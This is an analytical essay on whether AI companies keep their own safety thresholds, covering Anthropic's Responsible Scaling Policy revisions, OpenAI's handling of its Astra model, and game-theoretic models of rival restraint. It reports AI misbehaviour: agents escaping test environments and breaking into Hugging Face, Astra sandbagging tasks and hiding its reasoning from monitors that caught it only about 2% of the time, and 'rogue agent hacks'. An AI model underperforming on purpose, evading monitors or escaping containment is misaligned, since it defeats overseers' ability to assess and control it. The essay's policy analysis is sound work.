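In a later article on self-command, Schelling described a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. A patient could write a letter that would ruin him if it were sent, and leave it with the clinic. A doctor, for example, might confess his drug use to the state medical board and ask it to revoke his licence. The clinic tested the patient at random and sent the letter if it found cocaine. This arrangement put both the letter and the test in the clinic's hands. A developer that evaluates its own models has no equivalent of the clinic, so it can always decide that a borderline result falls below the threshold.

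Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave a more general account in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). By his definition, people bind themselves when they act now to make it more likely that they will carry out a decision later. The act must set off some process outside their own heads, so a firm resolution doesn't count. Ulysses did this by having his sailors tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begged for release.

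By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had become more doubtful about extending the idea of self-binding from individuals to constitutions. He took seriously the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. A society also has no one outside it to hold it to its commitments, as the sailors held Ulysses to his. The framers of a constitution can still slow repeal by requiring a large majority or a second vote by a new parliament after an election.

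A company has more ways to bind itself than a society does, because many outsiders can hold it to its commitments. A developer could place a billion dollars with a trustee who must give it away if the company releases a model above the threshold without safeguards. It could make the same commitment to its customers by contract. It could also just state publicly what it will do, but then it would risk only its reputation and the goodwill of its staff.

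### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, with each level meant for more capable models than the last. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before a model needed them. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

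The commitment had an exception from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. After this change the exception could apply in ordinary commercial competition as well as in an emergency, since a single careless rival would be enough.

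In October 2024, Anthropic also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". Autonomous replication means roughly a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Under the original policy, a model that reached the threshold would have needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Reaching the checkpoint leads only to more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because it had set the threshold provisionally and no longer thought such abilities, at the levels it first considered, called for ASL-3.

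That may well be correct. Nobody knew much about these abilities in 2023, and a company that could never correct a mistaken threshold would have to keep enforcing it. But outsiders had little evidence besides Anthropic's own explanation to judge whether it had learned something or merely found the old rule inconvenient.

Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had fallen short of its own requirements. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. These lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But in three of the four cases it listed, the remedy included rewriting the requirement. For example, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

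Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold and kept only a version of the higher one above it. Anthropic had already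 promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the day it made the announcement, so it would be unfair to call the change simple evasion.

The change came in a complete rewrite of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the company's old commitments into two groups. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic moved security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model's weights into the second group, and dropped the pause commitment. In their place, it promised regular Risk Reports on the dangers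 of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It also added some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic has revised the new text four times, and not every revision loosened it. Version 3.2 gave more power to an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.3 lowered the amount of damage that counts under the threshold for novel biological weapons, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. It also redefined the ability a model must have to meet that threshold.

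The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI can do, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold is not met if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI tools only brought it back up, even though AI has in one sense doubled the pace. Anthropic still listed that July text, version 3.4, as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

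### Who can change the policy, and who decides under it

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board and are supposed to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record what has changed.

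The chief executive can't rewrite the rule alone, so Hobbes's objection does not apply in its simplest form. But the trustees only have a right to be consulted about amendments and cannot veto them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic can publish a new version and act on it the same day, so the policy lacks even the delay that Elster found in constitutions. Ninety days' notice would have caused the company little difficulty in most years, and would have let staff and critics object to version 3.0 before it took effect.

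The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also normally decide what happens under the policy. Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report and ask colleagues to criticize it. The two officials then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear.

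As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. A company racing its competitors will find this argument the most tempting, so it makes sense to take the decision away from its executives.

Staff provide another check. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a lightly redacted copy. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance received the full version. Anthropic restricted access because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company promises not to punish people who report, and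 not to use contracts that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its procedures and, in some circumstances, an external review of the Risk Report itself.

These measures make it difficult to break the policy in secret. Among two hundred people, some will know enough to recognise a misleading report, and they can embarrass the company or resign. But they can't stop a release, and those who own stock may profit from it. The measures also wouldn't help against an amendment that the board has properly approved, because there is no breach to report if the new text permits the release.

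### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter statement to *Time* magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

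This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a pause of a few weeks. It also leaves out how a pause might affect everyone else. Williams and Freund point out that a company that stopped would credibly signal that it thought the risks were serious, which might prompt governments or rivals to deal with the collective problem. The forum essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* also objects that the case against stopping alone leaves out many of the possible effects of a pause. Nobody has good evidence on how large these effects would be, but a halt would probably attract more attention than a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the decision to go ahead.

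Anthropic's other reason concerned honesty. If crossing a threshold means very expensive safeguards or a complete stop, a company has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed, and outsiders would then get a falsely reassuring picture of what its models can do. Making the consequences less severe should make the company more willing to admit that it has crossed the threshold.

What happened next fits this prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to rule out the old research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company told investors it had met the new, higher one, based on what it expected from future models. One case can't settle the matter, since the models had also become far more capable in those nine months. The reasoning is sound, but it proves less than Anthropic needs. The Denver clinic attached an enormous penalty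 to a positive test and still got honest results, because the patients didn't run the tests. The trouble comes from combining a heavy penalty with self-testing. Anthropic removed the penalty when it could instead have let outsiders run the test, although it says that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports externally.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that dropping the implied commitment to pause was the biggest change in the new version. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that nobody can currently achieve the highest grade of security, which a strict reading of the old approach might eventually have required. He also thought that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". On this view, Anthropic could pause for a very long time,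 ignore its promise when the time came, or admit in advance that it would not keep it.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of making the commitment look firmer than it was. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasons for the change, but they agree that it gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct people who believed this. They report that some of those people now trust the company's other commitments less. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This is an honest description of the choice, but a reader of the 2023 policy could understandably have thought that Anthropic had already bound itself.

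Anthropic repealed the commitment through its ordinary amendment procedure, without using the exception in the text. Much of the defence rests on the claim that this exception had always made the commitment conditional. But by Anthropic's own account in version 3.0, the situation it feared, in which one developer holds back while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The amendment procedure did not depend on that situation or any other emergency, and required only the board's approval after consulting the Trust. The commitment was therefore conditional on both the exception and the power to amend. Readers could argue about the exception's wording and check whether a rival had met its terms, but the power to amend had no such terms.

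In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if it eliminated their jobs it would find them others, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, although no such change had occurred. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end an indefinite policy of this kind if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and leaves alone the benefits that employees have already earned.

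Anthropic kept its pause commitment for 29 months, which may be a reasonable time in a field that moves this fast. It gave no notice, since it published version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. The comparison with Pacific Bell is loose, because Pacific Bell's managers had employment contracts, while most people who relied on Anthropic's policy had no contract with the company. Anthropic's own staff are the closest match to those managers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. Someone who took a job there in 2024 because of the pause commitment has a better complaint than a stranger who read about it in a newspaper. Gilbert would still ask whether the company and the recruit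 had agreed on anything, since Anthropic had always called the policy a living document.

Williams and Freund were hostile to version 3.0 at first but ended up mildly in favour. They thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap were valuable, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. But they also thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in this without adopting the new reports. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they came to favour the new version mainly because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

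A commitment device is supposed to change what other people expect, as the house buyer's bet does. If two well-informed and fairly sympathetic researchers had already discounted the promise, it was doing little to change expectations by 2026. It may still have had some effect, though. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing different parts of the company to cooperate on work they would otherwise have put off, and the ASL-3 protections are its best evidence.

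The goals that replaced the commitment can also have a practical effect, even if no one calls them binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic chose this goal and judged for itself that it had met it.

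Anthropic has also held back development twice since February 2026, with no pause rule in force. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. In November it delayed its next model. Press accounts differ on what it delayed, but the most precise, a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), says it moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will not always punish a short delay.

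Anthropic has slowed down without a promise to do so, as a supporter of version 3.0 could fairly point out, but its leaders wanted those delays. A commitment device is meant for times when the leaders would rather go ahead, and the old policy gave outsiders no way to hold the company to it at such times. Its failure is therefore poor evidence about stronger devices that Anthropic did not try, such as a forfeitable bond or a contract with customers. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the company's latest voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic does so by adding them to the Responsible Scaling Policy, its board will be able to remove them without notice.

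## What have companies done when a model reached a threshold?

Astra is the best-documented case of a model reaching its developer's own threshold. OpenAI had defined Critical cyber capability before the model existed, announced during testing that it suspected Astra had reached that level, and later published much of its evidence. The other cases are less well documented. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each took precautions with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model with strong hacking skills, although none of its thresholds covered such skills.

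In the first three cases the company did roughly what its framework asked. It is harder to establish that the framework was the reason.

### From suspicion to release in 27 days

If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must protect it during development, even if it never plans to release it. The rating therefore restricts OpenAI's own researchers well before it affects any customer.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It said it was isolating test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

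Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework did require safeguards, but it is less clear how much work OpenAI had to stop. OpenAI has promised to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and in August it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. That may have been enough, either because OpenAI had listed its controls when it made the announcement or because a model that only might be Critical had not yet triggered the promise. An outsider couldn't tell which reading OpenAI was relying on.

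OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports most of the evidence, which came in over the next few weeks. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but the benchmark was a poor guide because Astra may have remembered some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a similar test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

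OpenAI's specialists also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to raise its own privileges in a hardened operating system.

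Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can meet OpenAI's definition by developing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or by carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many". A company that wanted to avoid the higher classification could have cited Irregular's results and kept Astra at High. OpenAI deserves some credit for taking the stricter reading.

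By then, though, OpenAI gave up little by adopting the stricter reading. In its 1 September post, it declared the threshold met and also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The 7 August decision is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI made it on preliminary results, before the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. The company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but without knowing the original launch date, outsiders can't tell how many of those 27 days were due to the delay. OpenAI never suggested that it might shelve the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing some of the work but would eventually release Astra.

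### What the Critical rating added

OpenAI released Astra to the public with its most advanced hacking skills largely switched off. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have access to them at first. Others could apply later through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. In tests OpenAI published, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw), compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

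The restriction hinders defenders, who use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to repair first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the restriction would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, had nearly the same restriction. It completed 5% of the same requests in its ordinary version and 90% with Daybreak Blue, so the restriction did not originate with the Critical rating. For Astra, OpenAI added a more cautious refusal setting for accounts it considers risky and a slow, staged rollout of Daybreak Blue. It also added a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions when customers let the model use tools, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

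OpenAI had first built a similar system for its own research, and estimated in August that monitoring there used compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computation a model does when it produces output. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. For example, if a training run cost $50 million, of which $30 million went on monitored inference (the figures are invented), monitoring would add about $6 million, or 12%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a spokesperson's assurance that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

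After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders decided that these safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, of which OpenAI published only a summary. The summary is fairly candid. In it, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before any other safeguards were applied. But OpenAI also reports that Astra was much better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning when told to.

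This second result affects the thresholds themselves. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of programming tasks and avoid getting caught, and the first layer of its monitoring system detected this about 2% of the time. If Astra tried to hide its abilities, the company wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the test shows that it can do this but gives little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. Hidden abilities could make Astra's ratings too low in biology, where it was rated High, and in AI self-improvement, where it was rated below High. This concern doesn't apply to its cyber rating, which was already at the top of the scale.

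OpenAI went ahead anyway, mainly because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions in other tests. The company said it would not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, and that it would share more about its approach in the coming months. That limit is also a threshold, and OpenAI thought of it only after it had a model that was hard to monitor.

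### Outside testers without a vote

Besides Irregular, the outside organisations that examined Astra before its release included the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and four private firms that tried to break the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the four firms found no way round the safeguards that met its criteria for a serious failure. The UK institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts on its own over many steps.

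These organisations' findings could influence the decision, but in OpenAI's account, none of them had a vote. In November, two months after the release, OpenAI went further and announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other research organisations would begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

The strength of the internal check is also in some doubt. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July, just before the Astra decisions, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

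### A rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and two weeks later it cleared Astra under the unrevised version.

The new version does not appear to have come out by early December. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company contains models during research, tests them before internal use and monitors them after release. The document doesn't replace the framework.

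The changes that OpenAI described in August add requirements for monitoring, security and evidence of alignment during training, so they don't make its rule easier for a model to pass. The delay is still a problem for outsiders, because while a safeguard is described only in a blog post, OpenAI can drop it without amending anything, and critics would have no clause to cite.

### The precautions of 2025

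In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections switched on for the first time. Its policy called for these protections if a model could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and tightened security around the model's weights.

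Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

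As far as outsiders could see, neither precaution delayed a launch. Each company announced the safeguards and the product on the same day. The threshold may have had its effect earlier, by giving the safeguards team a deadline, and Anthropic has said that its old policy worked in roughly this way. But the timing would look the same if the company had chosen a launch date first and then made sure that the safeguards, or the standard for them, would be ready by then. Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the launch.

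These precautions have one advantage as evidence, which is that the companies had few other obvious reasons to take them. No AI model had just broken into another company's systems, and newspapers were not asking Anthropic or OpenAI about bioweapons at the time. Blocking questions about pathogens also brings in little money and annoys some biologists. The two companies probably would not have chosen such similar protections, in the same narrow field and within two months of each other, if they had not each written a threshold for it.

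OpenAI treats Astra as High for biology because it passed the mark on three of four tests, but one of those passes depended on how the company counted refusals. On a set of 60 questions about laboratory know-how, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the mark of 80%. Many of its failures were refusals, which don't show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI counts every refusal as correct when it calculates an upper bound, and this raised the score to 90%. If refusals had counted as failures, Astra would have passed only two of the four tests.

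### Claude Mythos Preview

By contrast, no threshold was involved when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

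Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyber capability at the time, so Mythos Preview's cyber capability did not bar Anthropic from selling it to everyone under that policy. Anthropic still restricted access more tightly than OpenAI later did with Astra, which anyone could use for ordinary work.

Thresholds are still useful even if a worried company would restrict a dangerous model without one. Anthropic decided alone whether to restrict the model, whom to admit and when to stop, and it had given outsiders no standard for judging these decisions. If it had opened access to everyone a month later, a critic could have called the decision reckless but not a breach. Anthropic may also have had motives other than safety, since running a very large model for millions of users is expensive and limiting access to a few chosen firms attracts a great deal of attention.

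The case does weaken the argument from Astra. If a company will hold back a model's hacking skills when no rule requires it, OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra's is weak evidence that a rule was responsible.

### Would OpenAI have slowed down anyway?

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without its threshold, and a single slowdown proves little about whether a company takes its threshold seriously. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company that takes its threshold seriously would slow down 90% of the time in OpenAI's position, and a company that ignores its threshold would do so 70% of the time because it has just had a frightening accident. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the company slow down, raise the probability that it takes its threshold seriously only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

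The second figure has to be fairly high because any competent management would have stopped to fix what went wrong in July, with or without a framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and had broken into Hugging Face during one of the escapes. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

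OpenAI took several steps that summer, and some of them are easier to trace to the threshold than others.

| Measure | What prompted it, by OpenAI's account | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some frontier training | The Hugging Face incident | The latest models, including Astra |
| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | Higher safety and security standards for training | Future versions of Astra |
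| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | Wider monitoring, introduced after the incident | GPT-5.6 Sol and anything as capable |
| Monitoring of all other internal use of Astra with tools | The possible Critical finding | Astra |
| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | The incident and the possible Critical finding | Astra |
| Staged access to advanced cyber work | Astra's cyber capability | Astra, with similar limits on GPT-5.6 Sol |

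The threshold explains the extra monitoring better than it explains the pause and the hold, which drew the most attention in the press. OpenAI applied the extra monitoring only to Astra.

Reputation may also have played a part in the slowdown. OpenAI gave the news to Axios first, which suggests that it wanted the decision to be noticed. The announcement could advertise the forthcoming model's hacking ability and draw attention away from the recent hack of another firm by OpenAI's agents. A week later, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

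Government pressure is harder to assess. California already required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and in August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra. No available account reports that an official asked OpenAI to wait.

Some of these pressures depend on the threshold, so they don't compete with it as explanations for the slowdown. If OpenAI feared a lawsuit for ignoring its framework, or ridicule for releasing a model that met its own definition of Critical, then the threshold was affecting its decision through the law or public opinion. Without the published definition, there would have been nothing to sue over and less to ridicule. The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest rival explanation, because it would have embarrassed and alarmed the company even without a framework.

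A comparison within OpenAI avoids some of these difficulties. On 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra, the company released two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The management was the same, and the accident preceded these releases too. OpenAI rated both models High for cyber capability and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models, but not the full set it had built for Astra. The safeguards followed the rating, as they should under the framework.

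The safeguards also matched the models' abilities, and a company with no thresholds would presumably still spend more on guarding its most dangerous product. The comparison would better show the threshold's effect if one of the smaller models had been rated just above the Critical level and OpenAI had given it Astra's safeguards even though that meant missing a launch. In all the cases so far, the company had its safeguards ready within weeks and wanted to be seen as careful. None involved a developer that had a finished model, impatient customers, no recent accident and a threshold whose requirements it could not meet for a year.

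## Is it enough that rival companies adopt the same threshold?

A developer's losses from holding back a finished model for a year would depend on what its rivals did. If every developer adopted the same threshold and kept to it, none would lose customers to a less careful competitor, and the threshold might hold without help from auditors or courts. Whether it held would depend largely on how much a company could gain by being the only one to break it.

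### Two developers and one threshold

Suppose Heron's developer and a single rival have each finished a model above the same threshold, and neither has adequate safeguards. Each must decide whether to hold back or release without knowing what the other will do. These invented figures show what each outcome is worth to each company, counting profit, reputation and the managers' own wish to avoid a disaster:

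| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer holds back** | 4 each | 0 for the developer, 3 for the rival |
| **Heron's developer releases** | 3 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

If the developer is sure that its rival will hold back, it gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by releasing, so it has no reason to cheat. If it is sure that its rival will release, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by releasing. Usually it will be unsure. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the developer gets 4p on average by holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, by releasing. Holding back is better on average if 4p is more than 2 + p, which means that p must be above two-thirds.

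Game theorists call this an assurance game because each company wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Two companies that each see a 60% chance of the other holding back would both release and get 2, although both would prefer to wait and get 4. More rivals make the problem worse. If a single release removes the benefit of holding back for everyone, and the rivals decide independently, a company with five rivals needs each of them to be about 92% likely to hold back before it will do the same.

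Adopting the same threshold no longer suffices if the lone releaser's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to market would keep most of the customers for good. Releasing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back whatever the rival does, so the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back is worthwhile only if releasing carries an expected penalty of at least 2 − p, which is 1.1 if the developer is 90% sure its rival will hold back. If outsiders catch and punish only one breach in four, the penalty itself has to be at least 4.4, which is more than the 4 that each company gets from mutual restraint. Part of the expected penalty could come from a developer's own conscience, as with Bicchieri's norm followers, who would rather not release alone.

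The companies could also punish each other if they expect to face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, and then never holds back again. A company that releases alone gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Holding back is worthwhile if each company values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. The threat works only if each company can see what the other did and neither thinks that winning the current round would end the contest.

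### Which game are the companies in?

People who disagree about voluntary agreements often have different payoffs in mind. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying afterwards that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that were literally true, each company would hold back regardless of what its rivals did, and nobody would need an accord. Amodei told reporters that "we all need to work together", which sounds more like the assurance game.

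Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, evidently thinks the companies are in the prisoner's dilemma. He said the only way to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions. In terms of the example, he wants someone outside the industry to impose the penalty or lower the payoff of 5.

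President Trump's remarks fit both views. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and described a race between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no "second place". He could consistently think that American companies can trust one another but not China, but then the accord leaves out the rivals he worries about most. A company that believed there was no second place would also have no reason to worry about later rounds.

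Recent conduct is some evidence for the milder payoffs. Rugaber and colleagues note that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before it signed the accord, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Neither company waited for a rival to do the same, so holding back alone for a few weeks probably harms a company less than it does in the example, though this might not be true of a year.

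### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic makes three competitor-contingent commitments:

1. Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and will delay development and release as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
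2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.
3. Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

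"Highly capable" here means models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Zinner reported that Anthropic told investors in November it had met this threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't automate research would not trigger either of the first two commitments, which are the only ones that promise a delay.

The first two also leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one of the competitors has poor safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong measures. A company in the assurance game would behave the same way if it held back only when it was confident that everyone else would. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it could keep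 that promise without ever pausing.

A conditional promise of this kind can fail even if every company makes it. Suppose two developers each made the second commitment. If both had strong safeguards, each would have to match the other's. But if neither had them, both could release without breaking the commitment, because it doesn't require either developer to adopt strong safeguards first.

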